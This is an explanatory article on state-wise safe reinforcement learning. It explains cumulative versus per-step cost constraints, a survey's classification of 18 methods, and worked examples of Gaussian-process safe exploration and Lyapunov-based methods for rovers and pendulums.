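# Classifying state-wise safe reinforcement learning methods by timing, guarantee, assumptions, constraint evaluation and enforcement

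## State-wise constraints and the published classification

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that controls a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do. In the state-wise form, these limits must hold at every step, not just on average. The usual example is collision avoidance, since a self-driving car must keep clear of other cars throughout the trip. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) call *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* the first review of this field, and it includes a table summarizing 18 methods. A reader who even slightly misunderstands the definitions behind the table will misclassify methods.

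### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually state the learning problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* by Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) gives the example of cooling a data centre. The state $s$ is the sensor readings at one moment, such as temperatures and pressures. The action $a$ is what the controller does next, such as setting a new fan speed. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ follows. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward $R(s, a, s')$ is a number for that one step, which here could be the electricity saved.

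A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives a probability for each action. In most recent work the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and training means changing $\theta$. A run of the policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, and the score of the policy is the reward it can expect to collect along the way:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[R(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2, s_3) + \cdots\big]$$

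The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The only goal in ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$.

### Two ways to write a limit

Nothing in $J(\pi)$ stops the agent from letting the servers overheat for an hour if that saves enough electricity. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the room gets too hot can discourage this, but Dalal and colleagues explain that the agent has to overheat the room often enough for the penalty to affect its estimates of which actions are good. Safe reinforcement learning therefore tends to use a separate cost function $C(s, a, s')$, which rates the danger of each transition (a state, an action and the next state), much as $R$ rates its success. The designer must then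 choose what kind of limit to put on the cost.

The older answer limits the total. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the constrained Markov decision process, for whose theory they point to Altman's work of 1999. It sets a budget $d$ for the expected discounted cost of a whole trajectory:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[C(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \gamma C(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \gamma^2 C(s_2, a_2, s_3) + \cdots\big] \le d$$

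The policies that stay within the budget form a set $\Pi_C$, and the learner looks for the policy in that set with the highest reward. A problem may have several cost functions, each with its own budget. Such a budget is a cumulative constraint, which is still a common starting point. For example, *SGPC* (2026) opens its problem formulation with one.

A limit on expected total cost can still allow individual violations. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a plant whose temperature should stay below a maximum. The cost is high when the next state falls in the hot zone and low or zero otherwise, and the constraint keeps the average total over many episodes under a threshold. The plant can still enter the hot zone on individual occasions, which may be acceptable if the result is valve wear but not if it is an explosion.

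Zhao and colleagues give the stricter answer the name state-wise constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the same cost function and drops the sum. Every transition must satisfy a limit $w$ by itself:

$$\bar{\Pi}_C = \{\pi \in \Pi : C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w \ \text{ for every transition of every trajectory } \tau \sim \pi\}$$

The safe policy set is written $\bar{\Pi}_C$, with a bar to distinguish it from the cumulative set $\Pi_C$. The learner again looks for the highest $J(\pi)$, now inside $\bar{\Pi}_C$. A policy is excluded if it can produce even one trajectory with one transition above $w$, however safe its other transitions are. In the survey's example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Some later papers relax the limit to an expected value or a probability.

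Notation varies enough between papers to cause mistakes. In the 2018 data-centre paper, capital $C_i$ is the limit and lowercase $c_i$ is the measured quantity, the reverse of what a reader of the survey expects. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes $h(x_t) \le 0$ for every $t \ge 0$, where $x$ is the state. If the cost depends only on the state, this is the survey's constraint with $h = C - w$.

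### Ten steps, two trajectories

A trajectory can stay within a budget on total cost and still violate a state-wise limit. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps. One trajectory has a cost of 0.1 at every step, and another has a cost of 1 at one step and 0 at the other nine. Both have a total cost of 1, so both meet a budget of 1, but only the first meets a state-wise limit of 0.2.

Discounting makes the gap wider, because the budget in the formula above applies to discounted costs and the date of the bad step then matters:

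| | Cost 0.1 at every step | Cost 1 at the first step only | Cost 1 at the last step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Highest cost of a single step | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meets a state-wise limit of 0.2? | Yes | No | No |

With a discounted budget of 0.5, the steady trajectory would fail the cumulative test and the one that ends in a spike would pass, which is the wrong ranking if the spike is a collision.

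The budget also applies to an expectation, so it averages over trajectories as well as summing over steps. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) objects to the cumulative form because even the optimal policy can satisfy it while individual trajectories violate the pointwise constraint.

Conversely, satisfying the state-wise limit $w$ guarantees satisfying a cumulative budget $d$ only if $d$ is large enough. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that if no step from 0 to $H$ costs more than $w$, the discounted total cannot exceed $w(1-\gamma^{H+1})/(1-\gamma)$. For ten steps, $w = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is about 1.3. A policy that satisfies the state-wise limit therefore satisfies any cumulative budget at or above the bound, but may exceed a smaller one. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 0.2 at every step is state-wise safe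 but exceeds a budget of 1. It is therefore imprecise to call the state-wise constraint "stricter" without specifying $d$ and $w$.

If costs are never negative and both limits are zero, the cumulative and state-wise constraints allow the same policies for practical purposes, because an expected total of zero rules out any costly step except with probability zero. However, a cumulative method with a zero budget often fails to solve the state-wise problem, because the policy it learns can still violate the constraint. Zhao and colleagues report a finding from the work on AutoCost, one of the methods in their table, that standard cumulative algorithms fail to reach zero violations even with a threshold of zero.

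### Safe now and safe later

A controller that checks only the current state may detect danger too late to prevent a violation. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If a wall is 30 metres ahead and there is no room to steer around it, the car has not yet collided and its current cost is zero, but no action can prevent the crash. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines the safe set as the states that satisfy the constraint now, and the feasible set as the states from which the constraint continues to hold under the policy in use.

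How much this matters depends on the system. Dalal and colleagues concede that in an arbitrary Markov decision process an action may have long-run effects that later actions cannot undo. They restrict themselves to physical systems where changing one or a few actions is enough to satisfy the constraint, provided there is some slack in the limit, which the car at 30 metres no longer has.

Many of the survey's terms come from tools for looking ahead. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the future cost or risk of taking an action in a state. A good one would assign a high risk to "hold speed" well before the 40-metre mark. An energy function assigns each state a number whose sign or level shows whether the state belongs to a set that a controller can keep the system inside. For the car, one such function is the braking distance minus the gap to the wall. Its value is 10 in the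 example, and a driver who keeps it at or below zero never hits the wall. Barrier functions and safety indices are both energy functions, but in the survey's formulas a barrier function is zero or positive on the safe side, while a safety index is zero or negative.

The third tool, the Gaussian process, is used when the system itself is not fully known. It is a regression model that gives each prediction an uncertainty band, so a method can plan for the worst end of the band (for example, 26 degrees when the best guess is 24).

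### The table of 18 methods

Zhao and colleagues divide the methods first by timing. Training produces a sequence of policies, $\pi_{\theta_1}$ to $\pi_{\theta_n}$. In-training safety requires all of them to be in the safe policy set. Asymptotic safety, which the survey's text calls safety after convergence, requires this only of the policy that training converges to, so earlier policies may violate the constraint.

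The second division is based on how the agent is built. A hierarchical agent has a learning policy and a separate layer that checks each proposed action and corrects it if necessary. The survey calls this design "hierarchical" in its text and "structural" in its table. An end-to-end agent has a single policy that must satisfy the constraint without a correcting layer.

Four columns then describe each method:

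- Guarantee: is there a theoretical result that the method is state-wise safe?
- Assumption: what must be true of the system, or already in the designer's hands?
- Evaluation: how does the method find out whether an action or policy meets the constraint?
- Enforcement: how does it make the executed actions meet the constraint?

In the entries, white-box dynamics means that the designer knows the equations that govern the system. Black-box dynamics means that the designer can only query the dynamics, for example through a digital twin, which is a simulator of the real machine. Lipschitz dynamics have a bound on how much the next state can change relative to a change in the current state or action. The kinematic bicycle is a standard simplified model of how a car steers. A reachable set contains every state the system could get to while following a given plan. A Gaussian process is well calibrated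 if its uncertainty bands contain the true value as often as they should.

The yes and no entries under "Guarantee" come from the version of *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) in the proceedings of IJCAI, an artificial-intelligence conference. Some text copies of the survey are missing part or all of that column, so the entries are worth checking against the proceedings version. The years are those of the papers that the survey cites.

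| Timing | Agent | Method | Guarantee | Assumption | Evaluation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | Hierarchical | Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), 2020 | No | blank | Learned cost | Action sampling |
| Asymptotic | Hierarchical | Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), 2022 | No | blank | Learned cost | Action optimisation |
| Asymptotic | Hierarchical | Lyapunov-based Policy Gradient (LPG), 2019 | No | blank | Learned cost | Action optimisation |
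| Asymptotic | Hierarchical | RL-CBF, 2019 | Yes | White-box dynamics; well-calibrated Gaussian process | Learned cost | Action optimisation |
| Asymptotic | End-to-end | Lagrangian, 2019 | No | blank | blank | Policy optimisation |
| Asymptotic | End-to-end | SSAC, 2021 | No | Pre-defined safety-oriented energy functions | Learned value of future cost | Policy optimisation |
| Asymptotic | End-to-end | AutoCost, 2023 | No | blank | blank | Policy optimisation |
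| In-training | Hierarchical | Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS), 2021 | Yes | White-box dynamics | Reachable set | Trajectory sampling |
| In-training | Hierarchical | SafeLayer, 2018 | No | Linear cost functions | Learned cost | Action optimisation |
| In-training | Hierarchical | ShieldNN, 2020 | Yes | Kinematic bicycle dynamics | Known cost | Action optimisation |
| In-training | Hierarchical | HJB (Hamilton-Jacobi reachability), 2018 | Yes | White-box dynamics | Known cost | Action optimisation |
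| In-training | Hierarchical | Implicit Safe Set Algorithm (ISSA), 2021 | Yes | Black-box dynamics (digital twin) | Forward simulation | Action sampling |
| In-training | Hierarchical | Recovery RL, 2021 | No | blank | Learned cost | Policy optimisation |
| In-training | Hierarchical | MIND, 2022 | Yes | Perfect learned dynamics | Learned cost | Action optimisation |
| In-training | Hierarchical | Uncertainty-Aware ISSA (UAISSA), 2022 | Yes | Lipschitz dynamics | Learned cost | Action optimisation |
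| In-training | End-to-end | Stability, 2017 | Yes | Lipschitz dynamics; a default policy in the safe policy set | Known cost | Policy optimisation |
| In-training | End-to-end | SafeExpOpt-MDP, 2018 | Yes | Black-box dynamics | Learned cost | Action sampling |
| In-training | End-to-end | SNO-MDP, 2020 | Yes | Black-box dynamics | Learned cost | Action sampling |

Ten of the 18 methods have a guarantee. Nine of those are among the eleven in-training methods, and RL-CBF is the only asymptotic one. All ten also have an entry under "Assumption", which fits the survey's remark that every guarantee requires assumptions about the system or access to prior knowledge. Each "yes" therefore depends on the assumption in the cell to its right. For example, the guarantee for MIND holds if the learned neural network matches the real system exactly, which is a demanding assumption for a model fitted to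 data.

Six methods have a blank under "Assumption", and none of the six has a guarantee. The blank probably means that there is no proof and so no assumptions to list. A guarantee for these methods could still require assumptions. USL has a blank, for example, but according to the survey's text, a formal guarantee for it would require a perfect safety critic.

The timing column also needs care, because "in-training" describes what a method is meant to do, whether or not it succeeds. The survey defines an in-training method as one that always satisfies the constraint, even during training. The table lists Recovery RL as in-training, yet the survey calls safety violations under it inevitable, because nothing ensures that its critic recognises every unsafe action. SafeLayer, the method of the data-centre paper, is a milder case. Dalal and colleagues report no violations during training in their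 experiments, but the table still marks it "no" because its correction depends on a linear approximation that does not hold for most real systems. Several other cells are also open to dispute.

The survey's table lists "learned cost" for CSC, USL, LPG and SafeLayer, but its text describes two different methods. CSC, USL and LPG use a critic that estimates future cost, whereas SafeLayer learns how a safety reading changes over a single step.

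### The order of questions

Readers can classify a method that is not in the table by answering one preliminary question and then treating each column as a question, from left to right.

1. Does the limit apply to each transition, or to a sum? *Constrained Policy Optimization* is an easy one to get wrong. Its abstract promises near-constraint satisfaction "at each iteration", but an iteration there is an update of the policy, and the limit applies to the expected total cost. Dalal and colleagues set it aside for that reason. A method of this kind falls outside the classification, however well it performs.
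2. Must every policy used in training be safe, or only the final one?
3. Does a separate layer check and correct the actions, or does one policy carry the constraint?
4. Is there a proof of state-wise safety? A clean experimental record is not a proof, and neither is a proof about cumulative cost.
5. What does the proof require? The answer should name the knowledge or the access involved: equations, a simulator, a bound on the dynamics, a policy already known to be safe.
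6. How does the method find out whether an action or policy meets the constraint? It may compute the cost from a known formula, simulate one step ahead, consult a precomputed reachable set, or rely on a function learned from data.
7. What happens when an action fails the check? In action sampling the method draws candidates until one passes. In action optimisation it solves for a safe action close to the one proposed. In policy optimisation there may be no check on single actions at all, because the constraint enters through the update of the policy's parameters.

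## Whether safety holds during training or only after it

In-training safety requires every policy in the training sequence to be in the safe policy set $\bar{\Pi}_C$, while asymptotic safety requires this only of the last policy. Suppose a robot trains for a million steps, exceeds its limit on 1% of the steps in the first half, and never exceeds it again. Its final policy is safe, so the training run meets the asymptotic standard, but it fails the in-training standard because of the 5,000 earlier violations.

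Safety during training depends on the actions the system executes, which may differ from the ones the policy prefers. Many learners add random actions to explore. If those actions are unsafe, training is unsafe, even if the policy is safe after every update. A method can also be safe during training when its policy proposes dangerous actions throughout, as long as a correcting layer replaces each one before the system executes it.

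### Three routes to the safe policy set

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the distinction with three pictures of a learner moving through the space of policies.

Under asymptotic safety, the agent's policy can start outside the safe set and move gradually towards it under a soft penalty. The penalty usually comes from a safety critic, which a person may supply or the agent may learn from experience. Because no action is forbidden outright, the agent can explore freely and learn efficiently. However, its policies may be unsafe during training, and some may never reach the safe set because, according to the survey, convergence can be difficult.

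One way to achieve in-training safety is to fix a smaller set of policies, $\hat{\Pi}_C \subseteq \bar{\Pi}_C$, before training starts, typically with a control barrier function. Whenever an update carries the policy out of this subset, the method projects it back. The designer has to know a lot about the system to draw such a subset. For the car that needs 40 metres to stop, someone must know its braking power before the first trip. (RL-CBF also corrects actions with a barrier function, although the survey's table lists it as asymptotic, a placement open to dispute.)

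The remaining picture shows progressive safe exploration, in which the subset grows. The learner starts from a policy known to be safe, gathers data, and moves on to a larger subset $\hat{\Pi}_C^{i+1}$ only when the data confirm that all of it lies inside $\bar{\Pi}_C$. According to the survey, this approach needs less prior knowledge than using a fixed subset but explores more cautiously. The methods in the table that work this way are SafeExpOpt-MDP, SNO-MDP and the one listed as "Stability".

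### Certifying a map cell by cell

SafeExpOpt-MDP and SNO-MDP take their safety rule from SafeMDP, an algorithm that *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced for tasks such as driving a rover over unknown ground. The ground is a grid in which each cell $s$ has a safety value $g(s)$, and the rover may only enter cells where $g(s) \ge h$. (In the survey's notation, the cost is $-g$ and the limit is $-h$.) The algorithm is given the cell that each move leads to, but not $g$.

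It starts in one or more cells that the designer knows to be safe, and takes noisy measurements of $g$ as it drives. A Gaussian process turns the measurements into a band for each cell, with a lower end $l(s)$ and an upper end $u(s)$. The designer also supplies a Lipschitz constant $L$, a cap on how much $g$ can change per unit of distance $d$. A new cell $s$ then passes the safety check if some certified cell $s'$ satisfies

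$$l(s') - L \cdot d(s, s') \ge h$$

The value at $s$ is high enough even if the value at $s'$ is as low as the band allows and $g$ falls as fast as it can from $s'$ to $s$.

For example, suppose the rover starts in cell 1 of a row of six cells, one metre apart, with $h = 0$ and $L = 1$ per metre. The true safety values, which the rover cannot see, are 2.0, 1.6, 1.1, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.5, so only cell 6 is unsafe. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a measurement narrows the band only for the cell where the rover takes it.

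| Measurement | Band for that cell | Worst case one cell further on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, once | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0.6 | Cell 2 certified |
| Cell 2, once | 1.3 to 2.1 | 0.3 | Cell 3 certified |
| Cell 3, once | 0.7 to 1.5 | −0.3 | Nothing new |
| Cell 3, many times | 1.05 to 1.15 | 0.05 | Cell 4 certified |
| Cell 4, many times | 0.35 to 0.45 | −0.65 | Nothing new |

The rover stops at cell 4. Cell 5 is safe, but the rover can't certify it however much data it collects, because even if it knew the value at cell 4 exactly, it could only guarantee that the value at cell 5 is at least $0.4 - 1 = -0.6$. Turchetta and colleagues therefore measure their algorithm against the largest set that any algorithm could certify from the same start, which here is cells 1 to 4.

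The outcome in this example depends heavily on $L$. If the designer had set $L$ to 0.2, the method would have classified every cell in the row as safe after the first measurement, including the unsafe one, since $1.6 - 5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$.

A cell is certified only if it passes the safety check, the rover can reach it in one move from the certified set, and the rover can get back to that set through cells that pass the check. Suppose there is a pit one metre from cell 2. The pit's worst case is also 0.3, so it passes the check, but the rover must stay out if no safe move leads out of it. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) addressed the problem of returning before SafeMDP did. It first computed the best policy for getting back and then optimised exploration under a strict safety constraint, which is safe but possibly sub-optimal.

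Turchetta and colleagues tested both conditions on a digital model of 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain that included a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe move. A version that did not check for a way back soon got stuck. Another version that checked for a way back but not for steepness crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

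### SafeExpOpt-MDP

SafeMDP does not take reward into account, so it can spend time certifying states that are of no use. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with SafeExpOpt-MDP, in which reward is also unknown at the start and is modeled with its own Gaussian process.

At each step the agent measures reward and safety where it stands and sorts all cells into three groups. Safe cells pass the worst-case check and are reachable and returnable. Unsafe cells fail even in the best case, or offer no way back. All others are uncertain. The agent then plans twice. An optimistic plan treats the uncertain cells as safe, and a pessimistic plan treats them as unsafe. If $\hat{J}$ and $\bar{J}$ are the values of the two plans, the agent moves to the safe cell that maximises

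$$\bar{J} + \eta\,(\hat{J} - \bar{J})$$

where $\eta$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The bracket measures what the agent could gain if the uncertain cells turned out to be safe. In the row of six, a large reward in cell 4 would make the optimistic plan much more valuable, so the agent would go to cell 3 and measure from there. Without that reward it would have little reason to bother. In neither case does it enter a cell that is still uncertain.

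The method assumes deterministic moves, a safe starting set, and safety values that vary smoothly from cell to cell. Wachi and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not focus on all-or-nothing hazards such as rocks and cliffs, which limits the method's usefulness for a rover. Their safety result is probabilistic, and the designer adjusts the probability by changing the width of the band. They also prove that after a limited number of steps, the value the agent computes stays close to a weighted mix of the best optimistic and best pessimistic values. This is weaker than proving that the agent earns close to the best possible reward.

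In 100 runs on simple grid worlds, SafeExpOpt-MDP earned on average 0.774 of the reward of an agent that knew everything in advance, after exploring 7.4% of the grid. The 2012 method earned 0.740 and explored 8.6%, and SafeMDP earned 0.701 and explored 10.6%. The reported spreads are around 0.2, much larger than the differences between the methods, so these results are at most weak evidence for the ranking on reward.

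### SNO-MDP

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) aimed to provide the proof about reward that SafeExpOpt-MDP lacks. Their method, SNO-MDP, separates learning which states are safe from maximizing reward, whereas SafeExpOpt-MDP does both at once.

In the first stage the agent only enlarges the certified set. It looks for "expanders", certified cells where a favourable measurement would certify at least one new cell. In the row of six, cell 3 is an expander after its first measurement, because the upper end of its band is 1.5 and $1.5 - 1 \ge 0$. The agent drives to the expander with the widest band, staying inside the certified set and measuring on the way. It repeats this until every expander's band is narrower than a chosen accuracy $\epsilon_g$.

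In the second stage, the certified set stays fixed and the agent optimises reward inside it. The agent values each cell at the upper end of its reward band, so it visits promising cells it knows little about. The bands shrink as measurements accumulate, which makes these valuations less optimistic.

The theorems cover both stages. With probability at least $1 - \Delta^g$, every cell the agent visits is safe, and the certified set ends up containing everything that an agent could safely learn about at accuracy $\epsilon_g$. With high probability, the policy is also near-optimal for all but the first $t^*$ steps, with a shortfall of at most

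$$\epsilon_V^* = V_{\max}\left(\Delta^g + \frac{\Sigma^r_{t^*}}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is an upper limit on the value of any policy, $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward for one step, and $\Sigma^r_{t^*}$ measures the remaining uncertainty about reward. $t^*$ can be large, because it grows with the number of safely reachable cells and the time needed to cross the map, and halving $\epsilon_g$ multiplies it by at least four. The policy is also near-optimal only relative to the best policy inside the set that the agent can safely learn about. If cell 5 held most of the reward in the row of six, SNO-MDP could ignore it and still satisfy the theorem.

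Because the first stage is slow, Wachi and Sui add an early stopping rule called ES². The agent values certified cells at the lower end of their reward bands and cells that may turn out to be safe at the upper end, then computes the best policy using these values. If that policy stays inside the certified set, further exploration of safety is unnecessary and the agent moves on to the second stage. ES² keeps the near-optimality result. A variant called P-ES² also weighs each uncertain cell by its probability of being safe. It tends to stop sooner but loses the near-optimality result, though neither rule affects safety.

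The measured rewards come from a simulated 40 by 30 grid of real Martian terrain, in which slopes above 25 degrees counted as unsafe and the reward was a randomly generated smooth function:

| Method | Reward, as a share of what a fully informed agent earned | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 | 0 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 | 0 |
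| SafeMDP | 0.34 | 0 |

Without early stopping, SNO-MDP obtained less reward than SafeExpOpt-MDP despite its stronger theorem. The theorem does not cover the first $t^*$ steps, but the reward in the table includes them. In a separate test on synthetic 20 by 20 grids, SNO-MDP overtook both older methods after it switched to optimising reward. SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes stayed stuck in a local optimum because it had not expanded the safe region far enough.

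The survey's table lists "black-box dynamics" as the assumption for both SafeExpOpt-MDP and SNO-MDP. This is misleading for SNO-MDP, which takes the transition function as an input. The agent has to discover only which cells are safe and which are rewarding.

### Growing a region of attraction

The method listed as "Stability" handles actions whose effects are uncertain, unlike moves on a grid, where the agent knows where each one leads. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) considers a machine with continuous states, such as a pendulum that a motor must balance upright. The designer has a rough model of the machine's motion, and a Gaussian process learns the model's errors from data.

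Safety here means staying in the region of attraction. If the system starts in this set of states and follows the current policy, it stays in the set and eventually settles at the goal. A pendulum can lean slightly and still be in the region, but not so far that its motor is too weak to raise it. The region depends on the policy, so a poorly chosen update can shrink it.

The region can be found with a Lyapunov function $v$, an energy function that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like a bowl with the goal at the bottom. If, for some height $c$, one step under the policy lowers $v$ from every state where $v \le c$ (except the goal itself), the system can only move down the bowl, and the set of these states is a region of attraction.

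Since the dynamics are uncertain, so is the height after the next step. The method therefore uses $u_n(x, a)$, an upper bound on that height after $n$ measurements, for state $x$ and action $a$. A computer also cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid of points and demands a margin to cover the gaps between them:

$$u_n(x, \pi(x)) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau$$

The spacing of the points is $\tau$, and $L_{\Delta v}$ combines the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and $v$. Suppose a point has height 4, the model predicts a height of 3.2 after the next step, and the margin is 0.2. The point passes if the upper bound on the next height is below 4 − 0.2 = 3.8. If the uncertainty adds 0.5, the bound is 3.7 and the point passes. If it adds 0.7, the bound is 3.9 and the point fails until more data reduce the uncertainty.

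The practical algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Adjust the policy to reduce the expected running cost, with a penalty for points that come close to failing the check.
2. Find the largest height $c_n$ at which every grid point inside the bowl passes.
3. List the state-action pairs inside this region whose next state is certain enough to stay inside it.
4. Drive to the pair on the list with the widest uncertainty, try the action, and record what happens. The current policy serves as a backup that brings the system home.
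5. Update the Gaussian process and start again.

The exploratory action in step 4 can differ from the one the policy would choose. It is safe because it takes the system to a state from which the policy can recover. If an update in step 1 shrinks the region, the method can return to the previous policy.

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) laid the groundwork by showing how to learn the region of attraction through experiments on the real system, with a high probability of never leaving it. The policy was fixed in that work, but Berkenkamp and colleagues let it improve. They prove three results for an idealised version of their algorithm, all with high probability: the estimated region lies inside the true one, no experiment takes the system out of it, and after finitely many measurements the exploration matches that of an oracle with nearly exact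 knowledge inside the safe set. The practical algorithm keeps the safety results but not the exploration result.

The proofs require a well-calibrated model and a Lyapunov function supplied in advance, in addition to the Lipschitz dynamics and safe default policy listed in the survey's table. The default policy only has to stabilise the system in a small region around the goal, and Berkenkamp and colleagues stress that it is not safe elsewhere.

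The experiment uses a simulated pendulum and a small neural network as the policy. The starting model underestimates the pendulum's mass and ignores friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region. The pendulum had never fallen, and control had improved considerably. A pendulum has only two state variables, angle and speed. Each additional variable multiplies the number of points to check, so the same check on a robot arm with many joints would take far more computation.

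### What each timing costs

Methods that are safe only asymptotically can do damage before they converge, while methods that are safe during training can lose reward, which is harder to see because the agent never finds it. The grid-world tests of Wachi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this loss. An agent that was given the safe cells in advance but had to learn the rewards earned 0.841 of the full reward. SafeExpOpt-MDP, which had to learn both, earned 0.774. Learning about safety cautiously therefore reduced the reward by about 0.07, less than half of the 0.16 lost by having to learn the rewards. The loss would be larger on a map where the best rewards lie behind cells that the agent cannot certify as safe.

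In-training safety also requires the designer to know more at the start. Progressive methods need less prior knowledge than methods that use a fixed subset, but they still need a safe place or policy to begin from and a trustworthy limit on how fast things change. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) relaxes some of the other assumptions. It allows transitions that are both random and unknown, which none of the three methods above does. Its method builds a set of states from which the agent can stay inside the set for $N$ steps with high probability, and blocks actions that are not certified for that set. The method still needs a seed set and a known list of features in which the transition probabilities are linear. The paper's theorem certifies the calculation for a fixed set. If an agent keeps reusing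 the same data to update the set while it learns, the paper describes the procedure as a practical template that needs a further argument to be certified.

The clean safety records above also deserve some caution. In their experiments, all four Gaussian-process methods use a constant of 2 to set the width of the safety band, instead of the more conservative value in their theorems. Turchetta and colleagues explain that this aims for safety in each iteration, not jointly over the whole run. The experiments, all run in simulation, are evidence that a looser rule worked in these environments.

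### Simulation and hardware

Asymptotic safety is enough if all training takes place in a simulator and the policy stops changing before it reaches the real machine. The 5,000 violations of the robot at the start of this section would then waste only computing time. The designer still has to check that the final policy reached the safe set, and that the simulator is accurate enough for a policy that is safe in it to be safe in reality. In the pendulum example, the policy that was optimal for the faulty model balanced the real pendulum only within a small region, so a policy trained entirely in that model could have been safe in simulation and still dropped the real pendulum.

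An agent that learns on hardware needs to be safe during training when a violation would do serious damage. Sometimes it has to learn there because the necessary information does not exist anywhere else. Wachi and Sui give the example of a Mars rover, which gets close-up images of the terrain only after it has landed. A system that keeps learning in use also needs safety during training. If a self-driving car keeps adapting to its driver, every update produces another policy in the training sequence, and the car tries that policy on a public road.

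The two approaches can be combined. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using the rough model to design the initial policy, since most models are accurate close to the goal and get worse further away. A designer could therefore train in simulation without worrying about violations, use the result as the starting policy, and let a progressive method extend it on the machine. Before the first real step, someone must still establish at least a small region in which that policy is safe on the real system.

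## What a safety guarantee states

Two methods marked "yes" under "Guarantee" can have theorems that rule out different things. The theorem for SNO-MDP leaves a small probability that the rover enters an unsafe cell. A method with exact equations and bounded disturbances can rule out violations entirely. Other theorems in safe reinforcement learning bound only an average, so every run could still contain a violation. A reader has to find the exact inequality a theorem proves to know what the "yes" means.

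### Seven constraints

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven constraints that researchers use. In the table below, $c_h$ is the cost at step $h$, between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is the limit. The last two columns show each constraint applied to the same policy, whose runs last ten steps. Nine runs in ten have zero cost. In the others, the agent spends one step in an unsafe state, at a cost of 1, and this step is equally likely to be any of the ten. Costs are not discounted, and every limit is 0.2.

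| No. | What the constraint limits | Formula | Value for this policy | Within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_h \gamma^h c_h] \le \xi$ | 0.1 | Yes |
| 2 | Expected visits to unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_h \gamma^h \mathbb{I}(s_h \text{ unsafe})] \le \xi$ | 0.1 | Yes |
| 3 | Chance of an unsafe run | $\mathbb{P}[\text{some } s_h \text{ unsafe}] \le \xi$ | 0.1 | Yes |
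| 4 | Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_h] \le \xi_h$ for every $h$ | 0.01 | Yes |
| 5 | Total cost, with probability 1 | $\mathbb{P}[\sum_h \gamma^h c_h \le \xi] = 1$ | up to 1 | No |
| 6 | Cost at each step, with probability 1 | $\mathbb{P}[c_h \le \xi] = 1$ for every $h$ | up to 1 | No |
| 7 | The same, with a limit that changes | $\mathbb{P}[c_h \le \xi_h] = 1$ for every $h$ | up to 1 | No |

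The state-wise constraint $C \le w$ corresponds to number 6. Number 7 suits cases such as a speed limit that changes along a road. This policy reaches the unsafe state in 10% of runs, yet a theorem about any of the first four constraints could still hold for it.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses another constraint, a relaxed version of number 5 in which the discounted total has to stay within the budget only with probability $1 - \delta$. The policy in the table would satisfy this version if $\delta$ were 0.1 or more.

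### Turning a budget into step-by-step limits

Wachi, Shen and Sui also examine which constraints can replace others. In their definition, one constraint transforms into another if, for any limit on the original, some version of the other allows exactly the same policies. In one simple case, number 2 transforms into number 1 if the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in all others. In another, number 6 is number 7 with a constant limit.

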